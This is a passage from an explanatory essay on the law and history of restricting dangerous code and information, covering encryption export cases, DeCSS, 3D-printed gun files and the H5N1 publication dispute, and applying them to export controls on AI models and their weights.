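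FREAK depended on a bug that made some browsers accept a weak key they had not requested. Logjam exploited a weakness in the protocol that kept browsers from detecting that an attacker had changed their requests. Fifteen years after the United States dropped its limits on key length, browser makers and website operators were still removing support for the short keys.

### Encryption as a precedent for AI

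In June 2026, a week after the export directive against Anthropic, Franceschi-Bicchierai compared it with the PGP case. He called the attempt to control PGP "perhaps history's most spectacular failure" of this approach, under a headline about export controls that "didn't stop anyone". That is a fair description of PGP, but it leaves out the millions of people whose browsers had weak encryption for years because of the same rules. He also credits the end of the Zimmermann investigation with clearing the way for the encryption in Signal and WhatsApp, but the rules did not change much until four years after the investigation ended.

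The comparison also omits who holds the copies. Everyone who downloaded PGP had the whole program, whereas Anthropic's two models, Fable and Mythos, were hosted. Before the directive, only about 150 vetted organisations had access to Mythos. By some accounts, Anthropic cut off access within about 90 minutes of hearing from the government.

In *“Securing Model Weights” considered pointless*, Muffett applies the history to model weights. He lists cryptography among several failed attempts at control, but argues mainly from the Unix operating system, whose owner, AT&T, gave universities the source code under legal restrictions that people largely ignored. The Unix case is a good reason to doubt that a developer could give weights to hundreds of institutions and keep them secret, but it is weaker evidence about a developer that gives nobody a copy.

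PGP was also much easier to recreate than a leading AI model. One programmer could write it using known techniques, whereas training such a model takes computing power that few organisations can afford. The harms differ too. Encryption mostly protects its user, and the government mainly worried about losing access to information. Mythos can help defenders find flaws in their software, but it could also help attackers break into other people's. So the National Research Council's conclusion that wider use of encryption would do more good than harm doesn't automatically apply to such a model.

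The two cases are more alike in how the restrictions hurt permitted users. American software companies often sold weak encryption at home because making a separate version for export was expensive. Anthropic responded to the directive by withdrawing both models from everyone, including Americans.

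## Which code and which instructions may the law forbid?

The export rules on encryption treated a program as a product, even when its author wanted to publish it as research. In the 1990s three Americans, Philip Karn, Daniel Bernstein and Peter Junger, sued, arguing that this violated their freedom of speech. No appeals court in these cases held that the First Amendment protects all code, though people often sum up the results as "code is speech". The one appeals court that struck down the export rules withdrew its ruling within five months.

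### Karn and the two tests

In February 1994 Karn asked the State Department whether the arms export rules covered *Applied Cryptography*, a book by Bruce Schneier that printed the source code of several encryption methods. Officials said they did not. Karn then asked about a diskette containing the same code, and officials said it was a military item on the Munitions List.

In *Karn v. US Dept. of State* (1996), Judge Charles Richey of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ruled against Karn. Congress had barred courts from reviewing what officials put on the Munitions List, so only Karn's constitutional claims remained. Richey assumed, without deciding, that the First Amendment protected the source code together with the comments its programmers had added for human readers. In a footnote, he declined to rule on code without comments and remarked that source code is merely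 a way of commanding a computer.

The result then depended on which of two tests he applied. American courts generally use strict scrutiny when a government restricts speech because of its content. The government has to show that the rule serves a compelling interest and goes no further than necessary, and it usually loses. Courts use intermediate scrutiny when the rule's purpose is unrelated to the message. An important interest is then enough, as long as the rule doesn't restrict much more speech than that interest requires. In the standard example, *United States v. O'Brien* (1968), the Supreme Court upheld a ban on burning draft cards even though the defendant had burned his in protest.

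Code's function matters because it helps the government get the easier test, intermediate scrutiny. Officials who restrict a program because it encrypts messages can argue that they aren't restricting it for the ideas it conveys. Richey accepted this argument and applied intermediate scrutiny.

Karn objected that foreigners could already get the same code from the book or the internet. Richey treated this as a disagreement with the President's foreign policy, which he would not review. He added that without the rule, foreign intelligence targets would have more encryption products available. He also thought it rational to treat the diskette and the book differently, since Karn conceded that using the printed code took more time and effort.

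With that much deference, the government barely had to show that its rule worked. In *Karn v. U.S. Department of State* (1997), the D.C. Circuit sent the case back after President Clinton moved control of encryption exports to the Commerce Department. It did not endorse Richey's view of the First Amendment.

### Bernstein and the missing safeguards

As a doctoral student at Berkeley, Bernstein noticed that the export rules covered encryption but not one-way hash functions, which turn an input into a fixed-length output that is hard to reverse. He thought the distinction was absurd, because anyone could build an encryption system around a hash function. He wrote one called Snuffle to make the point, and its source code filled fewer than four printed pages. He described the method in a paper, in source code and in English instructions. The State Department told him he needed a licence to export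 any of them, and did not concede that the paper was exempt until after he sued in 1995.

District Judge Marilyn Patel ruled for Bernstein in 1996 and again in 1997. In *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* (1999), two of the three judges on a Ninth Circuit panel upheld her decision on narrower grounds. Judge Betty Fletcher wrote that cryptographers use source code to explain exact methods to one another, much as mathematicians use equations. She concluded that officials were licensing scientific expression when they made cryptographers get permission before publishing their code.

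A government may sometimes require a license for speech, but only with safeguards such as the fixed deadlines and prompt court review that the Supreme Court required in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965). Judges disagree about whether the censor must always be the one to go to court.

The encryption rules gave officials 90 days to decide an application or refer it to the President, who had no deadline. Rejected applicants could not go to court. They could appeal only within the Commerce Department, which had to answer "within a reasonable time". Officials asked only whether an export was consistent with national security and foreign policy interests, a standard vague enough to justify almost any decision.

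The government replied that it was regulating what the code did. Fletcher answered that source code can't run a computer until someone translates it into object code. She also objected that if any trace of function removed protection, the government could censor spoken words once people could operate computers by talking to them, as they now can.

Fletcher stressed that the ruling was narrow: "We do not hold that all software is expressive." She gave no opinion on object code. She also did not choose between strict and intermediate scrutiny, since a licensing scheme without safeguards fails under either. On her reasoning, the government might have kept a licence requirement for source code by adding clear criteria, firm deadlines and a right to go to court. She warned, however, that trying to stop the flow of scientific ideas would raise deeper objections.

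Justice Stewart's test in the Pentagon Papers case requires a direct and immediate danger to the country, and the government had not claimed that publishing Snuffle would cause one. The ruling therefore doesn't show how the judges would have treated code that might cause such a danger.

Judge T.G. Nelson dissented. He thought exporting encryption code was closer to conduct than to speech, because most people who obtain the code want to use it and could not read it. He wrote that Bernstein's own teaching might deserve protection, but that Bernstein should then have challenged the rules as officials applied them to him, not the whole scheme. Judge Myron Bright, whose vote gave Fletcher her majority, found some merit in Nelson's view and suggested that the Supreme Court might review the case.

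In September 1999, the Ninth Circuit's chief judge ordered a rehearing of *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice* (1999) before a larger panel and withdrew Fletcher's opinion. According to the Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*, a summary of the court record, the government loosened the rules before the rehearing took place, and in April 2000 the appeals court sent the case back to Patel.

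Bernstein then challenged the new rules. *Crypto Case on Indefinite Hold* (Bernstein, 2003) recounts that a government lawyer assured Patel that officials did not want researchers at a conference to email the government whenever they changed an algorithm. Patel relied on such assurances and dismissed the suit in 2003 because Bernstein faced no concrete threat of enforcement. She did not decide whether the new rules were constitutional.

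The government won the final round of Bernstein's case, on the ground that he no longer had anything to sue about. Later accounts misstate this outcome. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, writes that the State Department settled with Bernstein, and Mark and Scher write that the government withdrew the case.

### Junger, and what remains

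Junger taught law at Case Western Reserve University and wanted to post encryption programs on his website to show students how computers work. In 1997 the Commerce Department told him that its rules covered four of the five programs he had submitted. He could export the printed first chapter of his textbook, which contained encryption code, but the book in electronic form would need a licence if it included controlled software.

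In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas about programming. The trial judge had thought that the code's function outweighed anything it expressed. The appeal judges would instead consider function later, when weighing the government's reasons for a restriction under intermediate scrutiny. The government would then have to show that the harm was real and that the rule would reduce it "in a direct and material way".

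The judges accepted that national security could outweigh free speech, but found too little in the record to say whether it did here. They sent the case back to the lower court because the Commerce Department had just changed its rules. They had agreed with Junger that source code is protected in principle, but did not decide whether he could post his programs.

| Case | Is source code protected speech? | Were the export rules valid? | What happened next |
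|---|---|---|---|
| *Karn* (1996) | Assumed, for code with comments | Yes | The D.C. Circuit sent the case back |
| *Bernstein* (1999) | Yes, as cryptographers use it | No, because licensing lacked safeguards | The Ninth Circuit withdrew the opinion |
| *Junger* (2000) | Yes | Not decided | The trial court had to consider the amended rules |

Richey and the *Junger* judges both favoured intermediate scrutiny, but Richey took the President's word that exporting the code would do harm, while the *Junger* judges wanted evidence. For anyone who wants to publish code that officials consider dangerous, how much the government has to prove may matter more than whether code counts as speech. In 2001 another appeals court accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech and still upheld an order against distributing it.

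The law professor Orin Kerr, whom Rozenshtein quotes, objected to the reasoning in *Junger*. He argued that the best way to teach someone how a padlock works is to hand over a padlock, so by the court's logic a padlock would be speech about padlocks. Kerr has a point that the court's wording would make almost anything expressive. His objection matters less for the result, because the Sixth Circuit's approach still lets the government restrict code for what it does. Rozenshtein reads the *Bernstein* opinion more modestly, to mean that something can be speech even though it is code, but a court still has to ask whether the government is restricting what it expresses or only what it does.

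### Instructions for weapons

Bernstein's English instructions were almost a line-by-line translation of his program, and the Ninth Circuit thought they were, if anything, closer to the core of what the First Amendment protects. The government's lawyers also accepted that blueprints, recipes and how-to manuals are forms of expression. Such material can help someone commit murder, and under American law the supplier's responsibility depends mainly on what they intended or knew.

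The general test for speech that encourages crime comes from *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), in which the Supreme Court overturned the conviction of a Ku Klux Klan leader for a speech at a rally. A state may punish someone for advocating lawbreaking only if the speaker means to bring about imminent lawless action and the speech is likely to produce it. A manual rarely meets this test, because its readers may not act on it for years, if ever.

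In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), a federal appeals court held that the *Brandenburg* test, which protects people who argue for crime in the abstract, does not protect a publisher who deliberately helps criminals with detailed instructions. Paladin had published a book of instructions for contract killers. A hired killer who had bought it murdered three people in Maryland, and their relatives sued the publisher for damages. The court said the test would not protect someone who gave the same help in person either.

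Paladin had made this an unusually easy case by conceding, to get an early ruling on the law, that it knew and intended that criminals would use the book. Few publishers would concede as much again. Paladin later settled before a jury could hear the evidence. The relatives were also seeking damages for a book already in print, so their success did not give officials a way to stop a similar book before publication.

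That same year, the Justice Department reported to Congress on bomb-making instructions. It found that anyone could easily get them from reference books, underground publishers and the internet, and that some bombers had used such material. It advised that Congress could punish people who distributed instructions with a criminal purpose, but that the First Amendment would not allow a general ban. Congress followed this advice in 1999 by enacting what is now 18 U.S.C. 842(p).

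The provision covers teaching others to make or use explosives, destructive devices or weapons of mass destruction, and distributing information about how to do so. Either act is a crime if the person intends that someone use the information for a federal crime of violence, or knows that the particular person he is helping plans to use it that way. A chemistry lecturer who explains how explosives work commits no offence, even if a student later misuses the lesson, but she does commit one if she gives the same lesson to a student who has told her he plans to bomb a federal courthouse.

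In Britain, section 58 of the Terrorism Act 2000 depends much more on the information itself. A person commits an offence by collecting, recording or possessing information of a kind likely to be useful to a terrorist, and since 2019 by viewing it online. Prosecutors don't have to prove that the person planned or supported an attack. Defendants can plead a reasonable excuse, and the Act now gives journalism and academic research as examples.

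In 2009 the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, held that the information must by its nature call for an explanation, which excludes things like train timetables. But the court would not excuse a mentally ill prisoner who said he had collected terrorist material to provoke his guards. British police can therefore step in before anyone can prove a plot, but people with an innocent or foolish interest in the subject have to account for it.

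American prosecutors seem to use section 842(p) sparingly. In one case, a soldier at Fort Riley in Kansas pleaded guilty after giving bomb-making information to people online, including an undercover FBI agent. A judge sentenced him to 30 months in prison in 2020. British prosecutors bring section 58 charges more routinely, often together with other terrorism charges.

Convictions don't show whether instructions have become harder to find, and there seems to be no good measure of that. The American provision can't have reduced availability much, because it was written not to restrict library books or ordinary publishers. The British offence may discourage people in Britain from keeping or opening such documents, but it doesn't remove copies from foreign websites.

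### Are model weights speech?

People write source code and manuals for other people to read, whereas a computer produces model weights. In 2024 the Center for Democracy and Technology and Mozilla led a group of civil-society organisations and academics that commented on NTIA's study of open-weight models. According to Rozenshtein, the group cited the source-code cases and warned that courts might find that export controls on publishing weights "implicate the First Amendment" and hinder scientific dialogue.

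If weights are speech, a rule that requires a licence before anyone may publish them is a prior restraint, and it would need at least the safeguards that Fletcher found missing in 1999. The government could not avoid that requirement by saying that it only wanted to keep the weights from foreigners. Fletcher pointed out that Bernstein was asserting his own right to speak, whoever was listening, and that a rule against posting code online also kept him from reaching Americans.

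Rozenshtein, who generally supports open models, thinks the civil-society groups are wrong about the law. In his view, people share source code partly to explain ideas to one another, but they share weights so that a computer can run the model. A programmer can quickly understand a small model's code by reading it, but even an expert learns nothing from reading the model's weights without running it or analysing it with other software. He rejects the comparison with scientific data, which can also be unreadable in raw form, because people mainly use weights as instructions to a machine.

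He allows two exceptions. First, restricting weights might violate the rights of people who want to use the model, much as a ban on selling a video game would violate players' rights even if the game's object code is not speech. He thinks this would seldom matter, since most people use hosted models and don't need the weights. (By the same reasoning, users would have a stronger complaint about a government order that cut off a hosted model.) Second, someone might publish weights as a protest against AI regulation. The First Amendment would then apply, but the government could still win under intermediate scrutiny.

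Mark and Scher reach a similar conclusion by separating the parts of a model. The First Amendment probably protects training algorithms, because engineers write them as text and discuss them with one another. Weights are more like object code. Mark and Scher overstate their authority when they say the Ninth Circuit determined that object code is not protected expression. Fletcher left that question open, since Snuffle involved no object code.

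They also raise an objection to their own view. An architect can separate a skyscraper's structure from its decoration, but a language model's function is to produce language, so its functional and expressive parts may be inseparable. The objection is a better reason to protect a user's text than to protect the model file. A printing press also exists to produce language, but that doesn't make the press itself something people read.

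The strongest evidence for the civil-society side may come from how researchers work. Fletcher relied on cryptographers' statements about their use of source code, which the government had not rebutted. She mentioned, among other benefits, that colleagues could compile published code and test a working version. AI researchers can make a similar argument about weights, which others may need to check a result or study how a model works inside. A judge might reply that these researchers are sharing an instrument, like Kerr's padlock. But the judge would need evidence about the researchers' practice to decide that, not just the fact that nobody can read the numbers. Under Nelson's test, which depends on what most recipients want, the government would probably win, since most people download weights to run them.

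Even if courts treat weights as speech, the government will ask for intermediate scrutiny, arguing that it is concerned only with what a model can do. That argument is fairly strong for a model that breaks into computers by itself, but weaker for one that is dangerous because of what it tells people, such as how to make a weapon. Restricting the second kind of model looks much more like regulating content.

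Two rulings from 2025 bear on the question but do not settle it, and neither involved the publication of weights. In *TikTok v. Garland*, the Supreme Court upheld a law that banned the app in the United States unless its Chinese parent company sold it. Like Richey in *Karn*, the justices assumed that the First Amendment applied, used intermediate scrutiny and deferred to the government's judgement about national security. A few months later, in a suit over a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida declined at an early stage to hold that a chatbot's output is speech.

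## What happens when a forbidden file is already online?

By the time a court decides that the law may forbid a file, thousands of people may have copied it. Nobody can recall those copies, just as a developer can't recall the weights of an open model. This happened with DeCSS, a program that removes the copy protection from DVDs, and with the Liberator, a design for a 3D-printed pistol. Both are still online, but courts and legislators made them harder to distribute, mostly through laws that apply whether or not a file is still secret.

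### DeCSS and the DVD lock

In 1997, film studios began selling films on DVDs protected by an encryption system called CSS. DVD player makers paid to license the decryption keys and promised to keep them confidential. In September 1999, Jon Johansen, a Norwegian teenager, and two people he had met online extracted the keys from a licensed player. According to the Second Circuit's *Universal City Studios, Inc. v. Corley* (2001), he was apparently trying to develop a player for Linux, an operating system that no licensed player supported. His program, DeCSS, also let people copy a film to a computer with almost no loss of quality.

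Congress had passed a law against such tools a year earlier. The anti-circumvention rule of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids bypassing a technical lock that controls access to a copyrighted work without the owner's permission. It also forbids offering the public a tool that is designed mainly to bypass such locks, has little other commercial use, or is marketed for that purpose. Every three years the Librarian of Congress can exempt people who need to bypass a lock for lawful uses, but these exemptions don't cover supplying the tools, so someone who is allowed to unlock a film may have no lawful supplier of the software.

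By the end of 1999, hundreds of websites were posting DeCSS. The studios sent many of them letters demanding its removal, but some refused. In January 2000 they sued Eric Corley, who published a magazine for hackers, and two other people. Corley had included the program in an online article about it because he thought that leaving it out would be like printing a story about a picture without the picture. Corley took the program down when Judge Lewis Kaplan ordered him to, but he kept his links to other sites that had it and urged more sites to post it.

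Kaplan's final order, in August 2000, covered the links too. He knew DeCSS was widely available, but he hoped the order would deter others.

In 2001 the Second Circuit upheld the order, although it accepted much of the argument Corley's lawyers had made about speech. Programmers can read and learn from code, even object code, and a novel written in ones and zeros would still be a novel. But a recipe or a blueprint does nothing until a person understands and acts on it, whereas a program can unlock a film at the click of a mouse. The judges applied intermediate scrutiny because the law restricted DeCSS only for what it made a computer do. They compared the program to a skeleton key for jail cells, which a government could ban even if the key carried a slogan.

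Under this approach, the studios needed little proof of harm. They had only indirect evidence that DeCSS had increased piracy. Advertisements for pirated DVDs had multiplied after its release, and websites about compressing films recommended it. Kaplan thought it rational to assume that people would use such a program once it spread. A year before the Second Circuit's ruling, the judges in the *Junger* encryption case had wanted the government to show that the harm was real.

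Links raised a harder question, because a link both contains an address and takes readers there. Kaplan worried that a blanket ban would make people afraid to link to anything. He therefore required clear and convincing evidence that the person linking knew the program was on the linked site, knew it was illegal to offer, and kept the link in order to spread it. The Second Circuit upheld the ban on Corley's links without deciding whether the Constitution requires such a strict test.

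The judges had asked the government whether a court could also stop a newspaper from printing the addresses of bookshops that sold obscene material. They rejected the comparison because a court can stop a shop before it sells many books, while a linked file can spread around the world before anyone acts. The awkward result is that courts have more freedom to restrict publishing a file's location when the file is harder to contain.

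### Trade secrets, a Norwegian trial and a poem

In California, the DVD Copy Control Association, which licensed CSS, relied on trade-secret law instead. It sued Andrew Bunner and others who had posted DeCSS, and a trial judge ordered them to stop. The California Supreme Court held in 2003 that such an order did not necessarily violate free speech. But on 27 February 2004 a lower appeals court reversed the order because so many people had already copied the program that the association had not produced enough evidence that CSS was still a secret when the judge issued it. The court accepted that a brief or obscure posting might leave a secret intact, so a company that acts quickly could still win.

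Norwegian prosecutors charged Johansen under a law against breaking into data. An Oslo court acquitted him in January 2003, and an appeals court acquitted him again that December. The judges reasoned that he was entitled to access films he had bought. American studios therefore could not count on foreign courts to treat the program as they wished.

Protesters tried to show that no clear line separates code from speech by printing DeCSS on T-shirts, hiding it in images and setting it to music. In 2001 the American programmer Seth Schoen rewrote it as a poem of 465 haiku. A computer can't run the poem directly, so under the Second Circuit's reasoning it is closer to a recipe than to a program. Yet a skilled reader could turn it back into working software, as readers of the printed PGP book could. The court did not have to decide whether such a poem was illegal. The protest probably embarrassed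 the law's defenders more than it spread DeCSS, since anyone who wanted the program could already get a working version.

The law was more effective against companies. 321 Studios sold DVD-copying software to consumers, and in 2002 it asked a court to declare its products legal. In February 2004, eight days before the *Bunner* ruling, Judge Susan Illston barred it from selling any software that bypassed DVD encryption. People could still find free programs, but American companies could no longer safely sell such software in shops.

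The anticircumvention rules also burdened people with no interest in piracy. The Second Circuit suggested that anyone who wanted to quote from a film could record the screen with a camcorder, and saw no right to a better copy. The Congressional Research Service's *Anticircumvention under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act* describes how Edward Felten, a professor who had decrypted software protecting digital music, was warned that he could be liable if he presented his findings. Dmitry Sklyarov, a Russian programmer, faced criminal charges under the ban on supplying circumvention tools.

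### The Liberator and the export rules

On 6 May 2013, Defense Distributed, a group led by the Texas law student Cody Wilson, posted the design of the Liberator, a plastic pistol that fires a single shot. People downloaded it more than 100,000 times in two days. The State Department then demanded that the group remove it, saying that posting it might be an unlicensed export of technical data about an item on the Munitions List. Defense Distributed complied, but other people kept sharing copies.

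Defense Distributed sued in 2015. A year later the Fifth Circuit, by two votes to one, refused to let it post its files while the case continued. The majority did not decide whether the files were protected speech. It reasoned that a delay would harm Defense Distributed only temporarily, whereas any files posted in the meantime would stay online even if the government eventually won. Judge Warren had compared the harms of wrongly blocking and wrongly allowing publication in much the same way when he stopped the hydrogen bomb article. The argument was strong for designs that Defense Distributed had not yet released, but weak for the Liberator, which anyone could already download.

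In 2018 the Trump administration settled the case and agreed to let Defense Distributed publish. Several states sued to block the settlement, and on 31 July a federal judge in Seattle ordered the government not to carry it out.

In 2020 the government moved most civilian guns from the Munitions List to the Commerce Department's rules. It also created the special rule that keeps ready-to-print gun files under export control even when someone posts them online. The states sued again because they thought this rule left too many files uncontrolled. In 2021 the Ninth Circuit ruled that Congress had barred courts from reviewing the change, much as Judge Richey had found when Philip Karn challenged the Munitions List.

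### State bans and the 2026 ruling

In 2018, New Jersey's attorney general threatened to sue Defense Distributed unless it stopped publishing gun files for the state's residents. According to the Third Circuit's opinion in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (Krause, 2026), the company took the files off its website but then mailed them to customers on USB drives and memory cards. That November, the state made it a crime to give digital instructions for printing a gun or its parts to anyone in New Jersey who is not registered or licensed as a manufacturer.

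Defense Distributed put its files back online in 2020, but it now refuses access to people outside the United States and to people in New Jersey who lack a federal firearms licence. The two governments failed to remove the files from the internet, but they changed how the original publisher distributed them.

The company and the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group, argued that New Jersey's law violated the First Amendment because all computer code is speech. The Third Circuit rejected that argument on 12 February 2026. Judge Cheryl Krause wrote that the First Amendment does not cover purely functional code that nobody uses or intends to use to express anything. She compared such code to aeronautical charts, which another court had treated as products, like a compass. To decide whether the First Amendment covers a particular file, a court must ask what kind of code it is, who is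 using it to communicate with whom, what it is for, and what, if anything, it conveys.

Krause did not decide how this test applies to gun files. The company's complaint listed many types of file, including plain-text notes about gun laws, without explaining which ones the state had banned or what they expressed. The trial judge had offered the company a chance to add those facts, but it declined.

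Each side described the result in its own favor. The title of an article by the gun-control lawyers at Everytown Law, *In Groundbreaking Decision Third Circuit Finds No Constitutional Barrier to Regulating Distribution* (2026), overstates the result, because a better-drafted complaint could raise the question again. In *SAF Files Petition for Rehearing in New Jersey 3D Printing Lawsuit* (2026), the Second Amendment Foundation said that the dismissal rested largely on technicalities and gaps in the record. That is closer to what happened with the gun files, but it plays down a new test that will make other claims about code harder to bring.

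A court that does apply the test to gun files may find that the *Corley* reasoning fits them less well than it fit DeCSS. DeCSS unlocked a film after a click, but making a gun from a file takes a printer, materials and someone to assemble the parts, so more human decisions separate the publisher from the harm. On the other hand, few people download a printer-ready file to read it.

The Third Circuit refused to rehear the case in April. In August, Defense Distributed and the Second Amendment Foundation (2026) asked the Supreme Court to decide whether the First Amendment covers code that communicates something "without more". Edwards (2026) reported on 25 September, in *SCOTUS Directs New Jersey AG to Respond in 'Code Is Speech' Case*, that the Court had told New Jersey to respond, which does not mean it will hear the case.

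Other states are following New Jersey. Washington has passed a law covering both printed guns and their files, according to *3D Printed Weapons Keep Showing Up in Crime*. California has sued a company and several individuals it accuses of running a network that distributes gun files. 3D Printing Industry's *From Download to Deadly* reports that an analyst working for the state downloaded the files from a Californian internet address without any obstacle, even though California law already barred giving them to unlicensed people.

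Governments can also regulate the physical parts. A 2022 federal rule applied the law on finished guns to some kits and partly finished parts, and the Supreme Court upheld it in 2025. In August 2026 a federal judge in Texas held the rule unconstitutional on other grounds, but the order protects only the plaintiffs, who include Defense Distributed (Clements 2026, *Federal judge strikes down Biden-era ‘ghost gun’ restrictions*).

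### Did the friction reduce use?

Gun files became scarce on large platforms partly for reasons other than legal pressure. The printer maker MakerBot removed them from its public design library in December 2012, five months before the Liberator appeared. More recently, some printing companies and platforms have begun using AI to find and remove gun designs, according to the Tom's Hardware article *Federal judge strikes down ATF 'ghost gun' rule for 3D printed parts*.

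Removal also sent enthusiasts elsewhere. Wilson set up his own site for the files that MakerBot had rejected, and the pressure on the Liberator file did not stop people from developing better designs. *3D-Printed Guns Are Getting Good* (2026), published by Reason, a libertarian magazine sceptical of gun control, describes current designs as far better and easier to make.

Making files harder to get probably helped the film studios more than it helps the police. The studios lost money when many casual users copied films, so they gained if most people found copying too much trouble. A few determined people with printed guns can do serious harm, and they are the least likely to give up after a failed search. Still, some people who can't legally buy a gun may be impulsive or have little technical skill, and an extra obstacle might stop them.

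By 2000 one studio's own figures showed that it was earning about 35 per cent of its worldwide film-distribution revenue from DVD sales and rentals, so a year of free access to DeCSS had not ruined the business. This does not settle the question for DVDs, because most homes had slow internet connections, and sending a film could take hours even on a fast university network. Surveys would be better evidence if they measured how many DVD owners copied films before and after 321 Studios had to stop selling its software, and compared the change with that in a country where similar products stayed on sale.

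No published count seems to separate printed guns from other homemade ones. California police recovered 26 "ghost guns", meaning guns without serial numbers, in 2015, and an average of more than 11,000 a year from 2021 to 2025. The later figure includes guns that people assembled from kits and, according to 3D Printing Industry, auto-sears, which are small parts that make a gun fire automatically. The rise shows that the restrictions did not keep homemade guns rare, but not how many more guns people would have printed if anyone could have found the files on a mainstream site.

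Police could help answer that question by recording how each recovered gun's frame was made. If New Jersey's ban on files worked, printed guns there should have become less common after 2018 relative to guns built from kits, and relative to printed guns in neighbouring states without such a ban. Researchers would have to allow for the federal rule of 2022, which may have led some people to switch from kits to printing. They could also ask people convicted of making guns where they got the files, and whether they had first tried and failed to get them elsewhere.

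## What did the H5N1 flu dispute show about redacting science?

Courts considered DeCSS and the Liberator only after both had spread online. In late 2011, by contrast, an American advisory board reviewed two papers on bird flu before they were published. It recommended publishing both without key details, but about three months later it recommended publishing them in full.

### The ferret experiments

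H5N1 is an influenza virus that was devastating bird populations. The few people who had caught it probably did so directly from infected birds. More than half of those known to be infected had died, according to *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*. The virus did not pass from person to person, but health officials feared that it might mutate into a form that did and was just as deadly.

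Two research groups altered the H5N1 virus so that it could pass through the air between ferrets, the animals scientists most often use to study how flu spreads among people. Ron Fouchier's group at Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands sent its paper to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's group at the University of Wisconsin-Madison sent its paper to *Nature*. The US government had funded both groups.

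Neither group had shown that its virus would spread among people, and scientists later disagreed about what the experiments had demonstrated. But Fouchier's remarks encouraged alarm. He announced his result at a conference in Malta in September 2011. *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers* recounts that he called the experiment "stupid" and the result "very bad news", and described the virus as probably one of the most dangerous anyone could make. A *New York Times* editorial warned of "an engineered doomsday".

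### The board's two recommendations

The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity advises the US government on legitimate biological research that others could misuse. It had no legal power over the H5N1 papers, but officials asked for its opinion. According to *Engaging the normative question in the H5N1 avian influenza mutation experiments*, the board asked whether a malicious person, group or government could use the results to build a flu virus that would kill more people than the 1918 pandemic.

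In December 2011 the board voted unanimously against publishing either paper in full. It recommended that the journals leave out the details needed to repeat the experiments and that authorised researchers receive them privately. *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics* describes deliberate misuse as the board's main concern. Members also worried about accidents in other laboratories that tried to repeat the work, but at first gave this less weight. The Department of Health and Human Services accepted the recommendation and asked the authors and journals to follow it.

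*Engaging the normative question* calls the flu board's request unprecedented in the history of science. That is an overstatement, because Gregory Breit's committee held back fission papers in 1940. But Breit could point to the war to persuade authors and editors, while the flu board was asking for restraint in peacetime from scientists in several countries who thought their results would help prevent a pandemic.

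In January 2012 flu researchers announced a voluntary pause in this kind of H5N1 work. They first set it at 60 days, according to *A bio-objects approach to biosecurity*, but it lasted about a year. *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?* attributes it to 40 researchers. The pause stopped further experiments but did not settle what to do with the two finished papers.

After a World Health Organization meeting in Geneva that February, 22 scientists and health officials from 11 countries signed a letter calling for full publication. A few days later the US government asked its board to review revised versions of both papers, which included more information about how easily the altered viruses spread. In March the board recommended publishing both in full, although its members split over Fouchier's. *Nature* put Kawaoka's paper online on 2 May, and *Science* published Fouchier's later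 that year.

The board said it reversed itself because the research now looked less dangerous than it had in December. One member, the geneticist Ken Berns, gave a more practical reason in *One Study, Two Paths*. He said the members "couldn't make redaction work" because no good international system existed for passing the details to people who needed them and no agency was willing to run one. If Berns is right, the reversal is only weak evidence that the papers were safe to publish, since some members may still have thought them dangerous but seen no workable alternative.

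### Why the details could not stay half secret

The board's chair said that it did not want to keep the details from people with a legitimate need to know. But those people worked in many countries, for health ministries, veterinary services, universities and vaccine companies. Somebody would have had to decide who qualified, check them, send them the material and stop them from passing it on. The board proposed all of this when the papers were already written and due to be published in March.

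The law also made it easier, in effect, to publish the full papers than to share them with only a few hundred people. Freedom-of-information law might have obliged a US agency that held the papers to give them to anyone who asked. Classifying them would have prevented that, but it would also have kept them from most of the foreign scientists the board wanted to inform. Export law excludes published information that anyone can get, but details that a government released only to chosen foreigners could need a licence.

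Critics also feared that restricting the research would damage cooperation under the Biological Weapons Convention. A country that shares virus samples and is then refused the results may be less willing to share next time.

By December it was also too late to hide that H5N1 could become transmissible through the air between mammals, because anyone who had heard Fouchier in Malta or read the newspapers already knew. Redaction could only have hidden how the groups had done it. That might still have been worthwhile if it held back laboratories that could follow the details but not devise the experiments. Nobody seems to have estimated how many such laboratories there were, or how long they would have needed to work out the methods without the papers.

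### The Dutch export licence

The American board could only advise, but the Dutch government claimed a legal power to stop Fouchier's paper. It said European export rules on dual-use items covered his manuscript and required him to get a licence before sending it to a journal in the United States. Fouchier objected that the rules exempted basic scientific research. He applied under protest, and the government granted the licence.

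A Dutch court later agreed with the government that the exemption did not cover the paper. An appeal court set that ruling aside on procedural grounds, so the case did not settle whether a virologist needs permission to submit a paper abroad.

The licence requirement gave the Dutch government a power close to prior restraint, which an American official would have had great difficulty defending in court. But Dutch officials still had to make the same judgement that had divided the American board, and they also let the paper appear. Legal authority would have solved only part of the board's problem, because refusing a licence would have kept the paper out of *Science* but would not have got the details to the health officials who needed them.

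### The arguments over the research

Supporters of the research hoped it would lead to better surveillance, vaccines and treatments. If scientists know which changes let the virus spread between mammals, they can look for those changes in samples from birds and warn health officials early.

The value of that warning depends on whether people collect samples in the right places, sequence the viruses quickly and act on the results. The virus might also become transmissible through changes that neither group had found. These doubts reduce the expected benefit but don't eliminate it, because even patchy surveillance works better when people know what to look for. The argument also supports sharing the details widely, since the countries with the most infected birds need them most.

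Opponents argued that the possible harm was so great that even a small chance of misuse outweighed these benefits. Judge Warren had reasoned similarly about the hydrogen bomb article. But making a virus requires no fissile material, so lack of skill would be the main obstacle to misuse.

A flu virus that spreads easily could escape by accident from a well-intentioned laboratory, and it would be as dangerous as one released on purpose. Redacting a paper may reduce the number of laboratories that repeat the experiment, but it doesn't reduce the risk of an escape from the laboratory that has already done it. People who worried mainly about accidents therefore had reason to want a decision before the experiment began.

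### From papers to grants

The board had proposed a framework for overseeing dual-use biology in June 2007. According to *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?*, successive administrations still had not formally responded when the H5N1 papers arrived more than four years later. The government therefore debated the risks of the two experiments only after it had paid for them.

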